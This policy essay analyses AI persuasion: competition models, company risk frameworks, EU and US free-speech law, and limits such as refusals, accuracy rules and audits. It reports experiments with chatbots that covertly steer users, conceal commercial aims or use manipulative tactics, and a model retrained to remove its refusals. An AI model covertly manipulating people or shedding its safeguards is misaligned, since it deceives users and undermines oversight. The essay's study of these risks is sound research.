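Even a perfect tie would fall short of what Holmes wanted. Ten thousand people have changed their minds, and unless the campaigns reached the same voters, each person heard only one side. The voters are no better informed, even though their errors cancel in the vote count.

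Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study persuaders who choose what information to give a listener. They show that competition can, in general, increase or decrease the information revealed, and they identify the condition under which competing persuaders always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains that this condition, which economists call "Blackwell-connected", requires each persuader to be able, acting alone, to bring the listener to any better-informed state.

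Suppose two companies sell rival drugs, and one drug has a side effect that doctors don't know about. If the other company can run its own trial of that drug and publish the result, it will, because doctors will switch to its product. The side effect can then stay hidden only if nobody gains from revealing it. But if each company can test only its own drug, the other company can't reveal the problem, and adding more companies with the same restriction won't help.

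Two further assumptions matter for AI persuasion. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), persuaders send verifiable messages, so they can't invent a trial. According to *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the listener in Gentzkow and Kamenica's 2017 model receives every persuader's information before deciding.

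Theory is very optimistic about counterspeech under favourable conditions. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that when one persuader's gain is another's loss, they typically reveal everything, though it also cites models in which competition reduces disclosure. Wenhao Wu and Bohan Ye (2021) provide some laboratory support for the optimistic view in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, which found that two human persuaders who spoke publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than one did.

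A public debate with fact-checkers comes fairly close to these conditions, but private AI conversations don't. A chatbot can invent evidence, the listener usually can't tell, and a voter who spends ten minutes with one campaign's AI may never talk to the other's. Gentzkow and Kamenica's slides, *Competition in persuasion*, list First Amendment law among the traditions that expect competition to increase information. Their theory supports that expectation only where persuaders can answer one another in front of the same listener.

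Some participants in the conspiracy experiments did hear AI argue both sides, since the correction followed the misleading conversation. But the correcting AI had unfair advantages, because it spoke last, had access to what the other had said, and had the researchers' word that the other had misled people. Two campaign chatbots would each accuse the other of lying, and the voter would have no researcher to say which was right. Each chatbot could also accuse the other of partisan bias, the accusation that weakened ChatGPT's economics lessons.

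### What if whoever governs can buy a majority?

A contest between persuaders can also continue over many years, with power changing hands. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what political elites would do if AI let them shift public opinion cheaply. An elite needs at least half of the public on its side to adopt the policy it prefers out of two. It gains *H* if it succeeds, and pays *c*(*x*) to move a share *x* of the public from one side to the other. Moving twice as many people costs more than twice as much.

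An elite will pay to overturn a majority only if the cost is less than *H*. The largest shift worth paying for, Δ, satisfies *c*(Δ) = *H*, so an elite can profitably overturn any majority within Δ of one half. If a shift of size *x* costs *kx*² and *H* is 1, then Δ = 1 ÷ √*k*. Cheaper persuasion means a lower *k* and therefore a larger Δ.

| *k* | Δ | Cost of overturning a 60% majority | Majority that is safe from a rival |
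|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 60% or more |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 70% or more |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | Only 100% |

The first case is a single elite that stays in power but doesn't know which policy it will want next year. If 80% of people support one policy and *k* is 100, switching to the other would cost 9, far more than the elite would gain. If opinion is evenly split, switching costs almost nothing. The elite therefore either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, which makes later switches cheaper. When persuasion is cheaper, it moves opinion there faster and from a wider range of starting points.

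Suppose two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An even split is convenient for the current ruler, but equally convenient for the rival who governs next. The ruler may therefore prefer a majority Δ away from one half, just large enough that the rival won't pay to overturn it. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks". With *k* at 100, a ruler with 55% support can reach the safe level of 60% at a cost of 0.25.

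Cheaper persuasion makes it harder to secure a majority in this way, because the rival can persuade people cheaply too. When *k* is 4, the ruler would have to raise support from 55% to 100%, which costs 0.81. That is more than three times what a secure majority cost when persuasion was 25 times more expensive. In Kunievsky's simulations, when persuasion is cheap enough, both elites stop trying to secure majorities and opinion converges on an even split.

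The rivals cancel out in the sense that neither can build a lasting majority. But whichever is in power can win the majority it needs at little cost, so public opinion no longer restrains it. Holmes expected competition to test ideas, but in this model it only decides which rival governs next.

The model leaves out much of what matters for counterspeech. Only the ruling elite can move opinion in each period, so the opposition cannot reply until it takes power. Truth plays no part, and persuading people of a bad policy is as easy as persuading them of a good one. Opinions also stay fixed until a ruling elite moves them again, whereas most of the effect of a real AI conversation fades within months. These omissions probably make the model too pessimistic about countries with a free press and an active opposition. It fits better where a government controls most of the media and the opposition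 can speak freely only after winning power.

The model also assumes that both elites pay the same price, which makes it too optimistic when one of them controls a popular chatbot and the other has to buy ads. Kunievsky doesn't analyse that case, but his formula gives an idea of the result. If one side had a *k* of 4 and the other a *k* of 100, the first could raise its support from 40% to 60% for 0.16. Its rival would have to pay 1, as much as it would gain from winning, to undo half of that shift.

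## Which limits exist now, and does free-speech law allow more?

Almost no current limit stops an AI system from being persuasive. Google comes closest, with a threshold that its Gemini 3 models had not reached by August 2026. Most other rules restrict deception, particular political uses, or hiding that a speaker is an AI. American courts would probably accept some disclosure duties and a neutral cap on unsolicited automated messages, but would probably strike down a ban on training AI to persuade. These outcomes depend largely on whether AI output counts as speech, which the courts have not yet settled.

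### OpenAI dropped its limit

OpenAI used to have a capability limit on persuasion. Its draft framework for catastrophic risks, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The framework graded each risk from low to critical, and OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached medium for persuasion when OpenAI stopped testing for it in April 2025.

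The replacement, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to realise with the tools of 2021, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but doesn't say which of them it fails. It adds that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

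Severity is the most likely reason, because a manipulated election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. Persuasion might also fail the novelty test, since China's government was posting hundreds of millions of fabricated comments a year long before 2021. Measurability is more debatable. Experiments measure opinion change fairly well, but an unnamed safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and that handling misuse through terms of service was reasonable. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights manipulated media, told Fortune that the downgrade was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive.

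OpenAI could have kept studying persuasion under the framework without setting a limit, because it created a list of "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear risks there. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI left persuasion off even this list. His complaint seems fair. A definition of severe harm based on deaths and financial damage leaves out most political harm, however large, so the decision is weak evidence of how dangerous AI persuasion might be.

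OpenAI now mostly limits how people use its models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists investigations into influence operations, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The restrictions apply when a user has a forbidden purpose, however persuasive the model is.

European law has since brought the category back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It describes three tiers of capability for the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI therefore specifies no level of persuasive ability at which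 it would hold a model back.

### How Google tests for manipulation

Google's threshold takes the form of a capability limit triggered by a test result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a Gemini model that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments about the same topic. The researchers compared changes in belief and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

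Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, but Google found no significant difference in how effective the two models were. This is weak evidence that the newer model was no better at manipulation, because if the 421 people who talked to a chatbot were split evenly between the models, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 percentage points or more.

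Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" to give warning before a model reaches the real one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model stayed below it, with a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. If 20% of flashcard readers changed their minds (odds of one to four), a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of chatbot users did. The model card doesn't give the ratio that would set off the alert, so outsiders can't tell how close Gemini came. In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached none of the framework's thresholds.

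Google recommends only moderate security against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold. It reasons that the harm would come relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. So even Google, which has the strictest of these company policies, assumes that counterspeech and similar defences will work.

Other developers have made different choices. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities xAI assesses. Anthropic has dealt with persuasion mainly through its usage policy, which limits how people use its models. In September 2025 it dropped a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content and began to allow ordinary political work, but it kept its bans on influence operations, deceptive political content and targeting individual voters.

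OpenAI's rule depends on the user's purpose, while Anthropic's depends more on the method. A campaign that used AI to write an honest leaflet about its tax plan would break OpenAI's rule as it stood in April 2025 but not Anthropic's. The ban on targeting voters may limit persuasion less than it seems to, since personalising an argument added only 0.4 points in the largest experiments.

### Rules in Europe and the American states

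Governments have mostly regulated use as well.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | A manipulative or exploitative technique distorts someone's decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Use, and the sale of systems that do this |
| EU disclosure duties | Someone talks to an AI, or sees a deepfake or certain AI-written texts | Use |
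| EU Code of Practice | A company that has signed the code develops one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Possibly capability, at a level the company chooses |
| California's bot law | Someone uses a bot to deceive a person about its artificial identity, in order to influence a purchase or a vote | Use |
| State laws on political deepfakes | Someone distributes a deceptive fake of a candidate, usually close to an election | Use |

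Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses deceptive or subliminal techniques or exploits people's age, disability or poverty. Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that does significant harm. It would clearly cover a chatbot that lied to a pensioner until she emptied her savings account. It probably would not cover a campaign chatbot that won votes by piling up one-sided claims, because a regulator would have to show both that the technique was manipulative and that the changed votes amounted to significant harm.

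Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. People who publish deepfakes have to disclose them. AI-written text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest must also be disclosed, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act also requires providers to mark AI output so that software can detect it, though the European Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market.

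The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that signatories must assess and reduce to an acceptable level. In principle this could keep a highly persuasive model off the market, but each company decides what is acceptable. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its public summary under the code, names the risk but doesn't say how much persuasion would be too much.

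California's bot law took effect in 2019 and doesn't apply to bots that disclose that they are bots. More than half the states have laws that either ban political deepfakes or require labels on them. These laws cover fake images, audio and video, but not a chatbot that persuades someone through text. The federal government may also challenge these state laws in court. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that a December 2025 executive order targets state AI laws for lawsuits, partly on free-speech grounds.

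### How American courts test a speech law

The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a company may make its own models less persuasive for any reason. If a law required it to do so, a court would first ask whether the law restricts speech, and then whether the restriction depends on the speech's content.

A law is content-based if it singles out a topic or message, or if the government adopted it because of the message's effect on listeners. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the government must have a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to achieve it. Few laws meet this test. A ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral because it applies equally to a rally, a sermon and a concert. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, which must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary and must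 leave people other ways to communicate. If a law restricts no speech at all, the government usually needs only a rational reason for it, a test that almost every law meets.

A ban on persuasive AI could face the hardest test in American law if AI output is speech, and one of the easiest if it isn't.

### Who is speaking when a chatbot talks?

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. In his view, the AI has no rights, its developer built it to say almost anything and doesn't know what it will say next, and the user who asked a question is not the author of the answer. Salib wants governments to be able to pass safety laws about AI output without each law having to survive strict scrutiny.

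In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) replies that free-speech law also protects listeners. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In an earlier case, the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because booksellers who had to vouch for every book would stock fewer, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold thinks restrictions on AI companies would burden their users in the same way.

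He also compares an AI company to a newspaper editor choosing which articles to print, because the company chooses the training data, goals and guardrails that shape what its model says. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise this kind of editorial control when they rank and remove posts.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute agrees with Salib about listeners. It notes that the cases about a right to listen involved human speakers, and that a general wish to hear something doesn't give anyone a constitutional right to hear it. The postal case is a problem for this view because the propaganda came from China, and the Supreme Court has since held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American readers therefore had a right to receive speech from a source that had no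 right to speak. Salib's supporters would have to explain why a machine should be treated differently from a foreign government. Their best answer is probably that someone in China still meant to say something.

### Borrowing a test from copyright

The Knight essay proposes a compromise based on copyright law, where officials and courts have already had to decide when a machine's output has a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that he said his AI system had created on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that an author must be human. The Office looks at how much a person contributed creatively and how predictably the output followed from that person's choices. The essay would use the same two factors to decide whether the First Amendment protects AI output.

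A journalist who writes an article and has an AI tidy the prose would pass easily. A campaign worker who tells a swarm of AI agents to write, post and test thousands of messages would fail, because she neither chose the wording nor could have predicted it. An artist who selects and arranges images from hundreds of prompts would get protection for the selection and arrangement. In borderline cases, evidence such as drafts or chat logs would create a presumption in the speaker's favour. The presumption would be against the speaker when a system produces more than anyone could meaningfully oversee.

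This last rule would make the low cost of AI persuasion legally important. A volunteer who approves 50 AI-written replies a day could claim them as her own speech, but a campaign whose chatbot holds a million conversations could not, even if the replies were identical.

Barthold rejects any test based on how much human choice lies behind each output. He says Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, yet nobody doubts that the Constitution protects his paintings. A defender of the essay's test could reply that Pollock chose his colours and movements and decided which canvases to show. But the test may produce an odd result, because a propagandist who scripts a chatbot closely would get more protection than one who gives it a goal and lets it generate the arguments.

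The bigger weakness is that being denied copyright has different consequences from being denied free-speech protection. Thaler could not stop others from copying his picture, but he could still show it to anyone. If the picture were not speech, a government could ban it. Courts might reasonably require more human involvement to grant someone a monopoly than to protect them from censorship.

Barthold's strongest argument is that if AI output had no free-speech protection, the government could decide what chatbots must and must not say, and a president could require them to say that the 2020 election was stolen. Salib's position needs some safeguard against this, such as a rule barring governments from ever favouring one political viewpoint over another in AI output.

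### What the courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A teenager killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character, and his mother sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

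Conway drew on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody*. Barrett thought the First Amendment would protect a platform whose AI carries out its owners' decision to remove certain messages. She was less sure about owners who tell an AI to remove "hateful content" and let it decide what counts, because the AI would then be making the expressive choice. Barthold stresses that Barrett was only raising questions, and complains that other courts have treated them as answers in social media cases.

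*Garcia* resolves very little. It was an early ruling by one trial judge that binds no other court, and the parties settled before any appeals court could review it. The case also sought damages over a death, whereas a limit on persuasion would restrict speech before it had hurt anyone.

Laws on political deepfakes have fared badly in court. In 2024, Christopher Kohls challenged two California laws after posting a parody campaign ad that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. One law banned deceptive fakes of candidates in the months around an election and required a label on parodies. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, and would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. In August 2025, Mendez struck the law down as a content-based restriction that failed strict scrutiny.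 He also struck down the other law, which required large platforms to remove or label such fakes, because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts.

In January 2026, a federal judge in Hawaii also struck down that state's deepfake law, in a case brought by the satirical website the Babylon Bee.

None of these deepfake rulings depended on whether AI output is speech. Kohls made his video with AI, but he chose the joke and posted the video himself, so the court treated it as his speech. Even if courts accept Salib's argument, governments will still face strict scrutiny when they restrict what people say with AI's help.

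### A ban on training AI to persuade

The biggest obstacle to a ban on persuasive training is *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about marketing prescription drugs. Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies' salespeople used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont banned this unless the doctor agreed, partly because it considered the pitches too effective. The Court struck the law down, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it".

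Courts would usually treat a state's ban on persuasion as content-based, even if it covered every topic, because the reason for it would be the effect of the words on listeners. The state would then have to show a serious problem that milder measures couldn't solve. The evidence would be against the state, since covert persuasion had little effect over eight weeks of everyday use, and a short warning halved the effect of an open conversation. A ban would also stop companies from training chatbots to help people quit smoking.

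The outcome would be different if courts decided that AI output isn't speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that *Sorrell* concerned information recorded by people for other people, and shouldn't protect everything that goes into a machine. But the company could still argue that training is its own editorial work, because its employees chose the data and the goal even if they didn't choose the words.

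Narrower bans are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. A state could forbid companies to train models for fraud, because the First Amendment doesn't protect lies told to get someone's money. It could also require companies to get people's consent before using their private conversations to learn what changes their minds. Barthold accepts that states may regulate AI companies' data practices, and a privacy rule that covered every use of the conversations would avoid Vermont's mistake of singling out marketing. Such a rule would come close to a capability limit, since training a reward model for persuasion requires tens of thousands of conversations with measured effects.

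### A cap on automated messages

A cap is much easier to defend if it ignores what the messages say. The closest precedent is the federal ban on robocalls to mobile phones. In 2015, Congress exempted calls that collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants who wanted to robocall voters argued that this exemption made the whole ban content-based, and asked the Supreme Court to strike the ban down. In 2020, the Court agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional, but removed only the exemption and kept the ban. But a federal appeals court struck down a South Carolina robocall law in 2015 because it singled out political and commercial calls.

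Lawmakers would therefore have to resist exempting causes they like. They could justify a limit as protecting people from a flood of messages they never asked for, but not as reducing the influence of campaigns with better technology, because the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that governments can't restrict some speakers "in order to enhance the relative voice of others". In the same case, it struck down limits on campaign spending, partly because they reduce the amount of speech. A campaign would argue that a cap on messages reduces speech more directly.

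If a state had allowed each sender only 1,000 unsolicited automated messages a day, the group that texted 1.1 million Wisconsin voters could have sent just 21,000 in three weeks. The state could argue that other ways to communicate remain, because volunteers could still call, write and knock on doors. It would also have to define "automated" carefully, because in campaign texting a person usually sends the first message and AI handles only the replies.

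A cap on conversations that users start would be harder to defend. In 1943, the Supreme Court struck down a town's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets, because each household should decide whether to answer. Someone who opens a chatbot and asks about a ballot measure has chosen to listen, so the state can't justify the cap as protection for unwilling listeners.

### A duty to disclose

Disclosure duties force people to say something, so they also raise First Amendment problems, but courts often accept them. Businesses may have to include plain facts in their advertising to prevent deception. In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld rules that make political ads name their sponsors. A rule requiring a short statement that a chatbot is an AI resembles these rules. The statement is true, and it doesn't reveal who is behind the chatbot. Anonymity matters because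 the Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995.

A state could still lose in court by demanding too much, as California did when it required a label so large that it would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. Requiring campaigns to publish a chatbot's instructions would be legally riskier than requiring a simple label, because it would force them to reveal their strategy to opponents. But in the experiment that tested both, the simple label made no difference to persuasion, while showing people the instructions halved the effect.

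### The European alternative

European courts apply a more flexible test. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that the law sets out clearly and that are necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim. In practice, judges weigh the harm a rule prevents against the speech it restricts. Whether AI output counts as speech therefore matters less, because a government can justify restricting it either way.

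In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, by nine votes to eight. An animal rights group had wanted to broadcast an ad about the treatment of primates. The majority accepted the aim of stopping rich groups from distorting public debate by buying time on such powerful media, which American law rules out as a reason to restrict speech. But the majority also relied on campaigners' freedom to use other media. A European government could defend a cap on automated messages in the same way. A ban on persuasive ability would be harder to defend, because it would apply to the model in every medium and every use.

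## Would limiting AI capability work better than limiting use, speed or reach?

Limiting what AI systems can do would probably work less well against most persuaders than limiting how people use them to reach others. Outsiders can train a small public model to persuade, but a campaign or a scammer can't easily replace the phone network. Companies that run popular chatbots are the exception because they already have an audience. A limit on training would restrict them the most, but an outside audit would probably do more to stop them from secretly steering their users.

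The table compares seven kinds of limit. The effects are rough judgements, since few experiments have tested the limits themselves.

| Limit | Step it acts on | Likely effect | Main way around it | Cost to good uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping model size | Acceptance | Small | Better training of small models | Very high |
| Not training for persuasion | Acceptance | Moderate | Someone else does the training | Low to moderate |
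| Refusals | Production | Large on extreme topics, small elsewhere | Another model, or retraining | Low if narrow |
| Accuracy requirements | Acceptance | Large for false theories, small in policy debates | One-sided true claims | Low |
| Short, slow replies | Acceptance | About 30% less persuasion in one experiment | Longer conversations, or an uncapped model | High if applied to every chat |
| Identity checks, charges and volume caps | Delivery | Large for unsolicited messages | Stolen accounts, recruited senders | Moderate |
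| Audits for hidden instructions | Acceptance | Large for covert steering | Steering through training, or avoiding the auditor | Low |

### Capping the size of models

Capping the computing power used to train AI models would make them less persuasive. If the trend in the largest set of experiments holds, a hundredfold cut in that computing power would remove about a third of their persuasive effect. A persuader could make up much of the loss, because with the right training, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded about as well as a version of GPT-4o. A cap would also make models worse at everything else, from programming to medicine. People who propose such caps usually want to delay far more dangerous systems, and persuasion adds little to their case.

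### Not training for persuasion

A developer could let its models grow but avoid training them to persuade. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how much such training adds to a model's persuasiveness. They started with a small open-weight Llama model after someone else had removed most of its tendency to refuse. It still turned down requests to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites, after which it complied. They then trained it on a public collection of arguments. Finally, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed people's minds more.

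The researchers assigned 835 Americans to read texts from GPT-4, a neutral source or one of these versions. Participants rated their agreement with statements on ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC, before and after reading a text about each one. The AI texts were personalised.

| Source of the texts | Average change on the rating scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
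| The same, then trained on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then trained on pairs of arguments | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on arguments increased the change by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations. The pairs had no detectable additional effect, perhaps because they came from the same collection.

The study shows that a small team can train a model to persuade, but it is weaker evidence of how much more persuasive that training makes the model. Dalmiere and colleagues never tested the Llama model without the conspiracy training, so part of the gain from persuasive training may have come from repairing damage that the conspiracy training did to the model's writing. GPT-4's failure to beat a neutral text is also odd, given how well similar models do in other experiments. In a follow-up analysis in the same paper, GPT-4 beats the neutral text at low, medium and high levels of initial agreement,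 which contradicts the paper's own averages. The researchers didn't preregister their plan, and they measured opinions only once, right after each text.

In the largest experiments, a different training method made a measurable difference. It used a reward model to choose among draft replies. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations had no measurable effect. Banning one method would therefore leave persuaders with others that might work.

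A company could also train for persuasion without meaning to. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) warned that training models on customer feedback would teach them to tell people what they want to hear. A rule against training for persuasion would have to cover at least some training on this feedback, which companies also use to make chatbots helpful.

Barnes estimated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then reported their opinions. The team that trained the laptop model needed about 56,000 conversations, some 500 times fewer, so money is a weaker obstacle than she assumed. But outsiders who repeat the training still have to find an audience, so the rule would matter most for companies that already have an audience, which are also the easiest to inspect.

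### Keeping knowledge from the model

Another proposal is to control what a model learns about people. The law professor Martin Skladany, in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, wants lawmakers to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience research from training data, including work on loss aversion, herd behaviour and how time pressure affects decisions. Skladany argues that filtering a dataset before training is much easier than anticipating every trick a user might try later. Companies would document what they removed and show inspectors random samples, and governments could pay hackers who got a model to output banned material. He would allow exceptions for medical research and some educational tools.

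He concedes that a model might work out human weaknesses from ordinary conversation, but thinks this doesn't justify inaction. A bigger problem is that his ban probably targets the wrong knowledge. Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by making many claims, and in the largest experiments several strategies from psychology did worse than no strategy. A model that had never read about loss aversion would also be worse at warning someone that a sales pitch was exploiting it.

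A narrower capability limit would restrict what an AI knows about the person it is talking to. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) suggests that this could prevent some manipulation, but notes that an AI helping someone adopt healthier habits needs to know about that person. In politics, personalising an argument barely makes it more persuasive, so the restriction would achieve little there, and privacy is a better reason for it.

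### Refusals

Developers can train models to refuse some requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, with no attempt to get around its safeguards. The test counted attempts, so it doesn't show whether the models would have convinced anyone.

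If one chatbot refuses to help a recruiter, the recruiter can therefore try another. Someone with access to a model's training can also remove its refusals. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, which reported the team's earlier tests, warned that extra training may bypass safeguards where they exist.

Refusals do little harm as long as they cover only tasks like recruiting for terrorists. They could do far more harm in ordinary politics because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a popular model wrote leaflets in favour of rent control but refused to write them against it, the refusal would itself be a form of political influence.

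### Accuracy requirements

Requiring accuracy would preserve more good uses than the other changes to the model. In *Artificial Influence*, an early survey of possible responses to AI persuasion, Burtell and Woodside (2023) distinguish narrow from broad truthfulness. A narrowly truthful AI avoids statements it could feasibly have recognised as probably false. A broadly truthful one also avoids misleading people with true statements. They consider broad truthfulness more desirable but less feasible.

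Instructing a model to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly worse at debunking them. No other limit has been shown to weaken harmful persuasion so selectively. In a policy debate, though, the model could replace its false claims with one-sided true ones, and only broad truthfulness would rule that out.

Burtell and Woodside describe two ways to enforce truthfulness. An inspector could certify how a developer trained its model, or a person or another AI could judge individual statements after the model makes them. Certification could cover conversations that no outsider sees, but it assumes that inspectors can tell honest training from training that only looks honest. Judging statements is more direct, but it usually happens after someone has heard them.

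Any requirement that AI be truthful means somebody has to decide what is true. Barnes wanted companies to work on truthful AI, but warned that even a careful attempt could lock in its designers' biases and assumptions. This is less of a concern for claims about the date of an election than for claims about the effects of a minimum wage. A requirement that covered only well-established facts would avoid most of the problem, but would not affect most political persuasion.

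### Short, slow replies

Holding an AI's replies to a debater's length and speed removed its lead over coached debaters but left roughly 70% of its effect.

A cap on every conversation would have serious drawbacks, since someone who asks how to treat a burn shouldn't have to wait a minute and a half for 55 words. Applying it only to political conversations would require software to recognise them, and politics comes up when people ask about rent or jobs. A throttled chatbot could also regain some of its persuasive power by talking for longer, which the experiment didn't test because it allowed at most ten turns. The cap is easier to apply to campaign texts, but they are usually short already, so it may achieve less there.

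### Charges, identity checks and volume caps

Limits on messaging channels restrict delivery, as most successful defences against spam did. Even a small charge per message would curb a campaign that texts strangers as much as a large cut in the AI's ability would.

The table starts from the earlier estimate of $23 per persuaded person for the Wisconsin judicial race, where the group behind the chatbot sent about 110 one-cent texts for each reply.

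| Change | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|
| None | $23 |
| AI half as persuasive | $46 |
| Charge of one cent per text | $45 |
| Charge of five cents per text | $133 |

A one-cent charge on each text has almost the same effect on the campaign's costs as making its AI half as persuasive, because the campaign pays for 110 texts to get one conversation. The charge also leaves the model unchanged for teachers, doctors and everyone else.

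Hackenburg and colleagues cite a more general reason to focus on reach, which is that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is to each viewer. They also expect platforms to add more identity checks as AI improves, which would keep some persuasive systems away from their targets whatever the law requires.

A charge is unfair in its own way, because a rich campaign can pay it more easily than a tenants' association can. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with established rivals, and a flat charge would remove part of that benefit. Giving each sender a few thousand free messages would help, but large senders would then split themselves into many small ones. Preventing that would require identity checks, which make anonymous speech harder.

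Some persuaders would get around these limits. They could hijack accounts, pay real people to send messages, or post on social media, which is free unless the platform charges for it. None of the limits would restrain a company whose chatbot talks to its own users.

### Audits for hidden instructions

Auditors can find secret steering by such a company more easily than users can notice it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a shopping chatbot that had to conceal its intentions persuaded 40.7% of participants, about 20 percentage points fewer than without that restriction, but still a large effect. The researchers suggest independent audits of chatbots' instructions and behaviour, and a mandatory separation between a chatbot's recommendations and the company's commercial aims.

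Reading a chatbot's instructions is the easy part of an audit, but auditors also need to test what the chatbot does, because a company could build a preference into the model through training or have it search sources that favour one side. In the covert experiment on basic income, the chatbot raised the subject in 11% of the conversations that offered an opening. An auditor who held 30 such conversations would have had about a 97% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.89³⁰). A single mention would not prove bias, since an unbiased chatbot might bring up basic income too. But the auditor could find out whether the rates differed by holding a few hundred conversations with the suspect chatbot and with an unbiased version.

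The chatbot in that experiment would be harder to audit because it argued against each person's own view, so its answers could have looked balanced when added together. Auditors would have to pose as users with different opinions and compare the answers. A company that wanted a particular policy would usually push everyone in the same direction, which is easier to detect.

Audits take almost nothing away from ordinary users if auditors use test conversations. Their main weakness is that a foreign company or someone running an open-weight model can refuse to take part.

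### The case for capability limits

In 2021, Barnes listed "don't build anything too competent at persuasion" as one way to protect society. She thought it would be hard because everyone was so excited about building powerful AI. She preferred methods for telling manipulation from useful information, and AI systems people could use to filter what they read.

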